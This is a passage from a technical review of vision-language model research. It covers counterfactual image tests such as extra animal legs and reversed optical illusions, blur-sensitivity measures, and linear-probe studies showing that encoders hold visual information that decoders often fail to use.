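Changing a picture shows whether an answer depends on it, but only if the change matters to the question. If a photograph shows a dog with four legs, turning the sky grey shouldn't change the answer to how many legs the dog has. If an editor adds a fifth leg, the right answer becomes five, so a model that gives the same answer for both pictures must be wrong at least once, as with MMVP's pairs. Because a fifth leg contradicts common knowledge, a wrong answer also gives a clue to its cause. A language prior would lead to "four", while a miscount might just as well lead to "six".

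### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar count

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered well-known things so that a count was off, usually by one. They used image generators to give 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, and to add a stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to draw flags with an extra stripe, chessboards with a piece missing and Sudoku grids with ten rows. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

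Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. This shows that they had learned about the subjects, but the counts could have come from language priors rather than the images. The models nearly always failed on the altered versions.

| Subject | Right | Gave the expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
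| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Invented grids of dots or tally marks | 22.44% | 43.45% |

With optical illusions included as a seventh subject, the models averaged 17.05% correct, and 75.70% of all answers matched the expected one. These expected answers made up 91% of the errors (75.70 out of 82.95). On the five familiar subjects alone, the models averaged 9.2% correct, and 96% of their errors were the usual count.

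Random miscounting wouldn't produce errors so concentrated on one number. But the usual number is also a sensible guess when a model can't make out the legs, so the concentration doesn't show whether the expectation overrode the visual evidence or filled a gap in it.

In the invented grids, the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and the questions were about that cell. The models often gave the number that fit the pattern. This further complicates the explanation, because the researchers had made up the patterns, so the expectation must have come from the rest of the image and not from text or common knowledge. Even the animal errors depend partly on the image, because the question doesn't name the animal and the model has to recognize a bird before it can answer "two".

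The size of the effect varies between tests. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on pairs of normal and altered images, including one of a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Most of the models' errors again matched the usual count.

People have these expectations too. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers. After a 0.2-second look, the volunteers counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. After two seconds, the figures were 94% and 5%.

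### What context and hints change

If a familiar subject triggers the expected answer, hiding the context should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, for example by cropping an animal to its legs. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Cropping also makes the legs larger, but tripling the resolution of the full images raised accuracy by only about three points, so size probably explains little of the gain.

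Without the context, answers that matched the expectation fell by 41 percentage points. About 21 of those points went to right answers and about 19 to other wrong answers, which rose from 7.25% to 26.74%. The models relied less on the expectation, but they often still couldn't count.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested a milder change on four of the same subjects, flipping the image and using an unfamiliar name in the question. All 14 models improved, and accuracy on animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2%, but 58.9% of the answers across the four subjects still matched the usual count. When Vo and colleagues instead printed the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

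Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. A stronger hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed both models labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% for GPT-4.1 and from 0.2% to 8.3% for o4-mini.

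GPT-4.1's gain is weaker evidence of counting than it seems, because 68 of the 91 animals were mammals with five legs. A model that always answered "five" after the hint would have scored 75% without counting. After the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but 79% of its answers were other wrong numbers. Reliance on the usual number therefore can't have been the only cause of its errors.

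### Where the extra leg gets lost

Vo and colleagues tested whether the extra leg was encoded by training a probe on the encoder's features in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter decoder. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

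This looks like a clear utilisation failure, but the images of five-legged animals went through an extra editing step, so the probe may have detected traces of editing instead of legs. A second test avoids this problem by using plain drawings of four or five rectangles. On these, the probe scored 99.4% and the complete model 65.5%. The encoder can evidently register such a difference in simple pictures, and the decoder makes poor use of it even when there is no animal to suggest an answer.

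Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced the count through the decoder. They used 197 of Vo and colleagues' altered images, each paired with its normal version, and focused on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The model answered correctly for 138 of the normal images and 6 of the altered ones.

They trained a separate probe for each of the decoder's 36 layers to read a count from the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The probes learned from an ordinary counting dataset, so they couldn't have learned to detect the edits. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual count, at least one middle-layer probe gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the figure was 62.5%. Later layers tended to favour the usual count. These shares would be easier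 to interpret with a baseline, such as how often the probability of an arbitrary third number exceeded 50% at some middle layer.

A readable count may still have no effect on the answer, so Zhou and colleagues also swapped vectors between the paired images. They ran the model on a normal ostrich, replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the three-legged ostrich, and let the remaining layers finish. They measured the effect with the margin $t$, the model's raw score for the true count of the altered image minus its score for the usual count:

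$$\Delta t = t_{\text{after swap}} - t_{\text{normal}}$$

Swaps in the early and middle layers barely changed the margin. The average effect rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

Nothing after the final layer can change the result, so a swap there necessarily reproduces the model's output for the altered image. The last figure, 0.301, is therefore the edit's whole average effect on the margin. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by only $e^{0.301}\approx 1.35$, which helps explain why the answer so rarely changed.

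The small effect of the earlier swaps is more informative, because the probes could often recover the true count at those layers. This suggests that the model had the information at the right position and didn't use it. But the swap replaced only one vector, so the later layers could still attend to the patch tokens of the normal ostrich and recover the count of two from them.

### Classic illusions with the answer reversed

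In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Many VLMs correctly say that the lines are equal, but they may have either compared the lines or recognized a famous picture and recalled the textbook answer. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by making the lines unequal while leaving the arrowheads in place. They did the same for 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, and made control versions without the misleading parts. A model got credit only if it answered two opposite questions correctly, such as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different.

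GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. On the controls, it scored 96.6% when the targets were equal and 52.2% when they weren't. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second:

$$R=\frac{|91.72-4.45|}{|96.55-52.24|}\approx 1.97$$

They interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision, and a ratio below 1, as in the Qwen models, as a sign of weak vision. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. But a ratio near 1 shows only that the alteration reduced accuracy as much without the illusion as with it. A model that had never encountered the illusion would produce the same result if it tended to call nearly equal things "the same".

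Averaging the scores on original and altered pictures is a simpler check. A model that always gives the textbook answer gets 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures, for an average of 50%. All 15 models averaged below 50% on the illusions, so overall the scores gave no evidence that any of them could tell the altered versions from the originals. On the controls, GPT-5 averaged 74.4%. Scores differed sharply between some illusions. The largest Qwen3-VL model was right on 100% of the original Müller-Lyer pictures and 99% of the altered ones, but failed on every altered version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, which compares two circles surrounded by other circles.

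When Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to set aside its knowledge and judge only what was visible, its score on altered size illusions rose from 2.0% to 66.0%. They take this as proof that the model had the visual ability all along. But its score on the original illusions fell from 98.3% to 14.1%, and the average of the two scores fell from 50% to 40%, so the instruction mostly replaced one favoured answer with the other.

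For some of the pictures, Sun and colleagues measured how strong an alteration had to be for people to detect it about 95% of the time. They report that GPT-5 scored between 0% and 5% at every strength, so it missed changes that people reliably notice. The comparison is limited because it covers only some of the pictures and the threshold isn't a human score on the same questions. The results by strength are also hard to interpret because GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration grew stronger, when a larger difference should be easier to see.

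People also misjudge the original pictures, so a model that sees them as people do should get them wrong too. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this, recognizing equal sizes 90.9% of the time in the controls but only 26.5% of the time in the illusions. Its errors could have the same cause as people's, or the extra shapes could simply have disrupted its answers. When GPT-5 was shown the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion without any lines, it still answered that the lines were equal, which a person would not do.

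### Answers that survive blurring

Blurring an image is easier than editing it so that the correct answer changes, and it can be done with any benchmark. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognizable, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers stayed the same throughout for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 28.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 48.1% for a LLaVA model.

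Zhou and colleagues accept that a model can be justified in keeping its answer when an image is blurred, if the lost detail is irrelevant or enough of the picture remains. At the strongest blur, however, the models' accuracy was within four points of their score with no image at all, so little useful evidence can have remained.

That still doesn't show that the model ignored the clear picture when it gave the surviving answers. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the surviving answers were right 93.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues see this as credit for answers that don't respond to visual detail, but an answer that never changes is as right at the end as it was at the start. Since 92.7% of all the answers were right at the start, the accuracy of a subset that never changed will usually be close to that figure.

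Suppose half the questions are about absent objects, and a model uses clear images to answer every question correctly but answers "no" whenever it can't see anything. At the strongest blur, it will score 50%, and the half of its answers that stay the same will all be correct. The RePOPE results look much like this, with about half of the answers unchanged. The blur test can't distinguish such a model from one that never used the image for the questions whose answers stayed the same.

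Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, partly meets the objection by blurring only the region that the question is about. A program takes the main noun from the question, another finds the matching object, and the index compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the blur:

$$\text{VSI}=\sum_{t}p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_{\text{blur}}(t)}$$

The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the probabilities don't change. If "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and "no" rises by the same amount, the index is about 0.05, which is Zhang's threshold. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of samples fell below it. When the whole image was blurred, only 6% of samples tested on Qwen3-VL fell below it, so that model does respond to losing the picture.

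Even this index can't guarantee that the blurred region is relevant to the question. If a question is about a spoon and the image contains no spoon, there is no right region to blur. On POPE, the benchmark that RePOPE corrects, the program still found a region for more than 97% of the questions. When the object was absent, it must have blurred something else, and this should not have changed a correct "no".

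To test whether the encoders detected the blur, Zhang used 83 images for which Qwen3-VL's index was below 0.05. Probes on the six models' encoders distinguished the blurred versions from the clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' most likely token changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang concludes that the encoders pass on a signal that the decoders do not use.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. Zhang selected the images because one model's output had barely changed, so a low rate of changed answers was expected, at least for that model. The probes also detected only that something was blurred, and a feature that indicates blur may not contain the detail needed to answer the question. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probes' accuracy to get a gap of 0.66 to 0.71, but probes that guessed at random would be right half the time and still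 give a gap of 0.39 to 0.48.

Most of the insensitive answers on POPE were correct. Of the 20% of Qwen3-VL's answers with the lowest index, 10.5% were wrong, compared with none of the 20% with the highest. The pattern reversed on MMVP, where 15% of the least sensitive answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the most sensitive. A low index can therefore help select answers to check on some benchmarks, but it doesn't identify errors by itself. The results on altered counts are stronger evidence of failure, because a model that gives the same answer for both pictures must be wrong about one of them.

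### Whether newer models resist expectation better

GPT-5 did better on the altered objects than the five older models, getting 30.7% right. Much of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, perhaps because a model can check a chessboard square by square in words. It scored 4.8% on animals' legs. Grok-4, released the same summer, scored 17.7% overall. Size didn't help among open models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer expected for the unaltered object 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

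On size illusions, Sun and colleagues tested two generations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 20.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 2.0% | 50.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 12.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 41.1% | 50.7% |

On the altered pictures alone, OpenAI's newer model did worse than its older one, while Anthropic's did better. The averages show that neither company's newer model told the two kinds of picture apart better than always giving the same answer would. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how well the leading models of late 2026 answer from the picture when it contradicts expectation.

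Training for the task mattered more than size or release date. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, can mark the position of each object it counts, and Vo and colleagues used the number of marks as its answer. It counted the altered animals' legs correctly 74.4% of the time but failed on nearly all the game boards and every invented grid. Marking each leg separately makes the model less likely to give the usual number, because the total comes from the marks rather than from a word the decoder predicts.

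## Reading visual information directly from the model's features

A wrong answer seldom shows whether the encoder lost a detail or the decoder failed to use it. With an open model, researchers can examine the features directly. If a simple calculation on the features gives the right answer where the model gave a wrong one, the model had the information it needed. The probes that detected a fifth leg or a blurred region each used this method on one narrow test. Other studies have compared features with answers across many visual tasks, and one from October 2026 estimates how many of a model's errors are utilisation failures.

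### Two ways to read a feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's patch tokens distinguish a dog's front paws from its hind paws. For simplicity, each patch token here has three numbers instead of a thousand or more. In one photograph, a patch on a front paw has the vector (10, 11, 12). In a photograph of another dog, a patch on a front paw has the vector (11, 12, 13), and a patch on a hind paw has (12, 11, 10).

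A similarity readout compares the first vector with each of the other two and picks the dot with the higher cosine similarity. The front paw gets 0.99998 and the hind paw 0.989, so the readout picks the correct dot. Both values are close to 1, but only their order matters. The readout isn't trained, so it can't have learned the task from labelled examples.

A linear probe does learn from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in a vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

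$$p(\text{front}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training on labelled paws might produce the weights $w=(-1,0,1)$ and $b=0$. The sum is then 2 for both front paws and −2 for the hind paw, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The researcher tests the probe on photographs not in its training set.

If either method fails to find information, the features may still contain it in a form that the method misses. Cosine similarity can obscure a small difference between vectors that are otherwise similar, as with CLIP-blind pairs. A linear probe can detect that difference only if a weighted sum of the features captures it. Both methods therefore give a minimum for what the features contain.

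### Six tasks on which encoders beat their own VLMs

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with direct readouts from their own vision encoders. The four main VLMs all used the language model Vicuna, but each had a different encoder, which was CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The encoders were frozen while the VLMs were trained, so the readout and the VLM used the same features.

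Three of the six tasks are to match a reference dot in one image to one of four lettered dots in another. Depending on the task, the correct dot marks the same part of a similar object, a part with the same function (such as a handle), or the same physical point from a new viewpoint or in new light. The other three tasks are to identify which of two boxed objects is nearer, which of two pictures matches the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object.

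For the dots, Fu and colleagues compared patch tokens by cosine similarity, as in the example with paws. To find the odd object out, they compared one summary vector per picture. For style, they computed which features tend to occur together in each picture, regardless of where they appear, and chose the closest match. Only the depth task needed a trained readout.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP, read directly | VLM with CLIP | Same VLM, blank image | DINOv2, read directly | VLM with DINOv2 |
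|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match object parts | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Match parts by function | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Match points in a changed view | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Pick the nearer object | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Match art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Find the odd object out | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

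The direct readout was more accurate than the VLM on every task with every encoder. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from 15 percentage points for matching object parts to 45 for matching points in a changed view. With CLIP, supplying the image instead of a blank changed the VLM's accuracy by about two percentage points or less on four tasks. It raised accuracy by ten percentage points on art style and lowered it by six on the changed-view task.

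DINOv2 was the best encoder on five tasks when its features were read directly, but the VLM built on it was not the best on any. Ranking encoders by their VLMs' scores partly measures how well a decoder has learned to read each one. Poor reading by the decoder may also explain why LLaVA did so badly on MMVP with DINOv2 alone, although the image pairs lie far apart in DINOv2's features.

The readout receives the positions of the dots, while the VLM has to find them and read their letters. This advantage can't explain the whole gap, because the VLMs also fell about 22 points short of the readouts on both the style and odd-one-out tasks, which have no dots.

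### Three explanations for the gap

Fu and colleagues first checked whether information is lost as it passes through the model. For four of the tasks, they repeated the readouts on the visual tokens after the connector and after each decoder layer. Accuracy mostly held up, with the sharpest falls in the last layer, just before the decoder produces a word.

They then tested whether the wording of the questions was at fault. They put up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples of the task, leaving the model unchanged. Performance improved only slightly, so a better prompt is unlikely to close the gap.

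That left the decoder's use of what it receives. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the decoder separately, and on most tasks tuning the decoder raised accuracy the most. It also reduced the model's preference for certain answer letters. They measured this preference by the total variation distance between the model's answers $p$ and the correct ones $q$:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

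The distance is the share of answers that would have to change letter for the totals to match. On matching object parts, tuning the decoder cut it from 0.337 to 0.078, but tuning the connector raised it to 0.391. Fu and colleagues conclude that the decoder is the bottleneck. On other tasks they tested, however, tuning the connector alone cut the distance, from 0.259 to 0.118 on art style and from 0.386 to 0.105 on the odd object out, so part of the problem may be how the connector presents the features.

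A tuned decoder is also effectively a very large probe. If it succeeds at a task, the features were good enough for that task, but the original decoder may not have been able to use them.

Some results point to the encoder instead. SigLIP's direct readout scored 24.8% on matching parts by function, no better than guessing, so either SigLIP doesn't encode function or cosine similarity doesn't capture it. Fu and colleagues also tested three widely used VLMs whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, and found most of the same gaps. One of them, InternVL, did no better on tasks where its encoder's readout was weak.

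### Probes on BlindTest's circles and lines

In BlindTest, the gap between two circles can be narrow enough to fall inside a single patch, so the encoder might lose it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked this with linear probes on two of the smallest open models they had tested, Phi-3.5 and a model from the LLaVA-OneVision family. The probes classified whether two circles touched or overlapped, and how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy, using features from either before or after the connector. The four closed models in the main comparison had done much worse on both tasks, but the probes were not run on those models, whose encoders are undisclosed.

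So in these two open models, neither the encoder nor the connector loses information about the gap or the crossing. This is less certain for images other than the drawings. The circle images combine four diameters, 16 distances and four angles, for 256 layouts at each image size. If the probes were trained on some of these layouts and tested on the rest, nearly every test image closely resembled one in the training set. A probe could then succeed without features that represent touching in general, such as whether a dog's nose touches a window.

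### From the encoder to the written answer

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at three points in several VLMs (after the encoder, after the connector and on the decoder's output) and compared them with the models' written answers. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder | Connector | Decoder's output | Written answer |
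|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an everyday object | 7% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Name a dog's breed | 7% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Name a bird's species | 7% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Count one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

The drop in accuracy is most striking for dog breeds. A larger decoder helped somewhat, as LLaVA's successor LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of the breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, but probes on its encoder scored about 91%. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data, because only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds.

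But the probe and the VLM had different tasks. The probe received labelled photographs of every breed it would have to name. The VLM had to match each breed's appearance to its name using whatever its training had included. A person who could easily tell a whippet from a saluki but had never heard either word would also fail this test. The result is good evidence that the encoder separates the breeds, but weaker evidence that the decoder doesn't use the difference. Asking the VLM whether two photographs show the same breed would be a fairer test.

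On spatial relations, the full model instead outscores the probe. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses this information, but their own scores contradict that. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.0% of these questions correctly and its 13-billion-parameter version 74.0%, while the encoder's probe got only about 50% for both. The language model got 25.6% without images, so the answers must have relied on the encoder's features. Those features must therefore contain enough information to support at least 74% accuracy.

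The probe probably fell short because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the patch tokens before training it, which discards most of the information about where things are, even if the model's features contain it. Li, Koh and Du had found the same weakness in CLIP's pooled vector.

Chandhok and colleagues also altered photographs to see which properties matter for recognizing objects. Reducing a picture to its edges lowered the accuracy of the probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder by 15.6 points, while cutting it into a grid of 16 pieces and shuffling them lowered it by only 4.4. They infer that these models, unlike people, rely on texture more than shape. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because an edge drawing also removes colour and background, while one piece of a shuffled photograph can still show a dog's whole head.

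### What happens inside the decoder

Liu and colleagues followed visual information through the decoder by reading the stored value vectors of the visual tokens at each layer. They used six tasks that require either outlining objects or matching points between images. In LLaVA-OneVision, results on the outlining tasks improved until layers 14 and 15 and then worsened steeply. Results on the matching tasks improved in layers 7 to 10 and then declined more slowly. The researchers suggest that later layers mainly produce text.

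They also found a loss before the decoder. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder started as SigLIP and was then trained further with the rest of the model. On all six tasks, the original SigLIP features did better than the features that reached the decoder after this training. On one set of outlines, for instance, the original features scored 59.1 and the later ones 51.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the further training, but they measured the later features after the connector, which could also be responsible. Either way, even a decoder that used everything it received would lack some visual information that the original encoder provided.

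The decoder made up for part of this. Its best value vectors beat its own input on all six tasks and the original SigLIP on three. A decoder can rearrange the features so that a simple readout works better, though it can't add facts about the image. These figures also favor the decoder, because they come from whichever part of whichever layer scored highest.

Words can affect the visual features if they come before the image. When Liu and colleagues began with a sentence saying that the picture showed a highway at night, the score for outlining objects in such pictures rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A false description lowered it to 62.1.

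In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues compared the readout with the model's answer on each question. On 33.3% of the art-style questions, the model was wrong and the readout from its value vectors was right. They treat this as accuracy that the model could gain. But each question has only two options, so a coin flip would also be right on half the questions the model got wrong. The share of the model's errors that the readout gets right is therefore the more useful figure.

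| Task | Questions the model got wrong | Share of these the readout got right | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match art style | 46.2% | 72% | 50% |
| Judge visual similarity | 20.7% | 89% | 50% |
| Match object parts | 64.0% | 12% | 25% |

On style and similarity, the model often failed to use information in its features. The readout was right on 72% of the style questions the model missed. If the features gave the answer to some of these questions and the readout was at chance on the rest, they gave the answer to about 44% ($0.44+0.56/2=0.72$). On object parts, the readout was nearly always wrong when the model was, which is worse than chance. Both probably tended to choose the same wrong dots. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of unused information on this task, and the model's errors are more likely due to weak features.

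### Estimating the share of utilisation failures

These studies compare overall scores or a few hundred questions. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what share of a model's errors are utilisation failures. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, such as the colour of a traffic light, and gave the models a list of permitted answers. The 6,074 photographs came from a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the objects and labelled their attributes.

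An error counts as a utilisation failure if the visual tokens contain enough evidence for the right answer, and as a representation failure otherwise. Veikherman and colleagues read the tokens inside the decoder, so a representation failure in their study can begin in the encoder, the connector or the decoder's layers.

Their probe, VELens, uses the decoder's vocabulary. At each layer, it takes the visual tokens inside the object's box and multiplies each one by the matrix that the decoder normally uses to choose its next word. This ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a red traffic light, the score of a token is the share of the other colour words that rank below "red":

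$$s=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}(u)>\text{rank}(\text{red})\right]$$

Here $T^-$ is the set of other colour words. If "red" outranks nine of ten, the score is 0.9. VELens averages the scores within the box to get one number per layer, and a small trained classifier combines these numbers into a single prediction. A second probe checks whether the object itself is detectable in the box, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes are positive. The best combination had an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

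The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If the probes were perfect, these would be the shares of errors that were utilisation failures.

### Allowing for an imperfect probe

Let $\mu$ be the true share of utilisation failures, and $d$ the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. Let $r$ be the probability that the probe finds none when there really is none. The errors without evidence contribute $r(1-\mu)$ to $d$, and any evidence that the probe overlooks adds to this. So

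$$d\ge r(1-\mu),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mu\ge 1-\frac{d}{r}$$

Nobody can measure $r$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead add visual noise to the object's box, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and measure how often the probe then finds nothing. They assume that the true $r$ is at least this high, since the probe should find nothing at least as often when a picture has no evidence as when the evidence is weakened.

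For LLaVA, the probe finds no evidence in 15.6% of errors ($d$), or 156 out of 1,000. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the noisy pictures. If it correctly reports an absence only 69.3% of the time, at most $156/0.693\approx 225$ of the 1,000 errors can lack evidence, so at least 775 must be utilisation failures. For Qwen, the probe finds no evidence in 300 of 1,000 errors and in about 77% of the noisy pictures. At most $300/0.769\approx 390$ errors then lack evidence, so at least 610 are utilisation failures.

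A matching calculation uses pictures with everything around the object blurred to give an upper bound. Blurring raised detection on LLaVA's errors only to 88.8%, so the upper bound rules out very little.

The lower bound depends on the assumption about noise. Veikherman and colleagues chose a noise level at which people can still identify the object, but the probe usually found nothing. The noise may have removed the evidence from the model's features, or the probe, which was trained on clean pictures, may have failed to detect it. In the second case, the rate with noise overestimates $r$, which makes the bound too high. Clean pictures can also contain misleading cues that noise destroys. If most tables are brown, the tokens for a table may favour "brown" even when the model has not registered that table's colour.

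LLaVA's result is less sensitive to this than Qwen's. LLaVA's lower bound stays above 50% as long as $r$ is above 31%, while Qwen's falls to 50% if $r$ is 60% instead of 77%. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that most of LLaVA's errors on these questions are utilisation failures, but the same conclusion about Qwen requires the assumption to be nearly right.

VELens also scores only the correct answer. If the tokens for a red traffic light ranked "green" first and "red" second, "red" would still score 0.9, and the probe might count that as evidence. If the model then answered "green", its answer would reflect its features rather than a failure to use them.

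As a check, Veikherman and colleagues made the text tokens attend more strongly to the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their division of the errors, although about three-quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained uncorrected. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that a related method, which highlights image regions that matter in the decoder's deep layers, raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training.

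### When the probe learns the task

A probe trained on labels can learn a rule that the model never had. Veikherman and colleagues sorted their dataset's detailed labels into a few categories and put "octagonal" under "triangular". A model that described a stop sign as "round" was therefore marked wrong because the correct answer was "triangular". A probe trained on these labels can learn to group octagons with triangles, and then appear to find evidence for the labeled answer in the model's features. The model's error comes from not following an odd labeling convention, so it isn't evidence about its vision.

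VELens is less prone to this problem than an ordinary probe, because it takes its scores from the decoder's own vocabulary and training only sets how to combine the layers. It also worked on colours, materials and shapes left out of its training.

The usual check on a probe is a control task. Chandhok and colleagues retrained their probes on randomly shuffled labels. On LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, accuracy fell to 4.7% for dog breeds and 23.8% for counting, no better than guessing. But a randomly assigned label has no connection with its picture, so no probe could predict it for a new picture, however much it was able to learn. The low scores rule out mistakes such as having the same pictures in the training and test sets, but they do little to confirm the paper's conclusion that the original probes had read the answers from the features.

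A stricter control keeps the random rule the same in both sets. A researcher could divide the dog breeds into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to predict which group a dog belongs to. The probe may do very well if the features separate the breeds, even though no model has a concept of these groups. A good score for a real category, such as hunting dogs, would therefore have to clearly exceed the score for arbitrary groups to show that the model categorizes dogs the way people do.

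Testing without the image checks for a different problem, that the answer can be guessed from the text. The language model behind LLaVA-1.5 named 11.6% of dog breeds without pictures, so the probe's 91.9% can't be due to questions that are easy to answer without the image. The check matters most for probes placed after the question in the decoder, such as those that Zhou and colleagues used for the legs of altered animals. The vectors there mix image and text, so a probe that does as well without the image is relying on the text.

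### Information the model can't find or doesn't use

VELens receives the object's box from human annotators, but the model has to find the traffic light by itself in a photograph that contains 17 objects on average. If it reports the colour of a nearby car, the error meets the definition of a utilisation failure. But the model may have used the car's colour correctly, in which case it needs a better way of finding the object.

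Whether information counts as present also depends on how powerful the probe is. The raw pixels of a photograph contain the direction a dog faces, and a large enough network could extract it. If researchers used such a network as the probe, every error on a clear photograph would count as a utilisation failure, and the division would be useless. They therefore keep their probes simple, so their results describe what is easy to read from the features.

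Features can also contain the information in a form that is hard for the model to use. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds directions in the features of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models that represent visual concepts, and reports that models make particular errors more often where these directions overlap. For example, if the directions for "red" and "orange" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a purely red patch scores 1 for red and 0.6 for orange, and a little interference from a neighbouring object could make orange score higher. A probe trained to separate the two colours might still succeed, so the model's error would technically be a utilisation failure, although better-separated features would also have prevented it.

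Finally, a probe can read information that the model doesn't use in its answers. A feature may be a by-product of the encoder's training that the decoder never learned to use. To find out whether an answer depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

Chandhok and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4V and Gemini because outsiders can't access their internal features, and the leading closed models now have the same restriction. Most of the models in these studies have between half a billion and 13 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% are for two of these models on questions about colour, material and shape. Veikherman and colleagues say that counting and spatial relations would need a different probe, because the evidence for "three dogs" or "left of the table" isn't contained in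 any one box.

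## Blocking attention, steering activations and teaching new names

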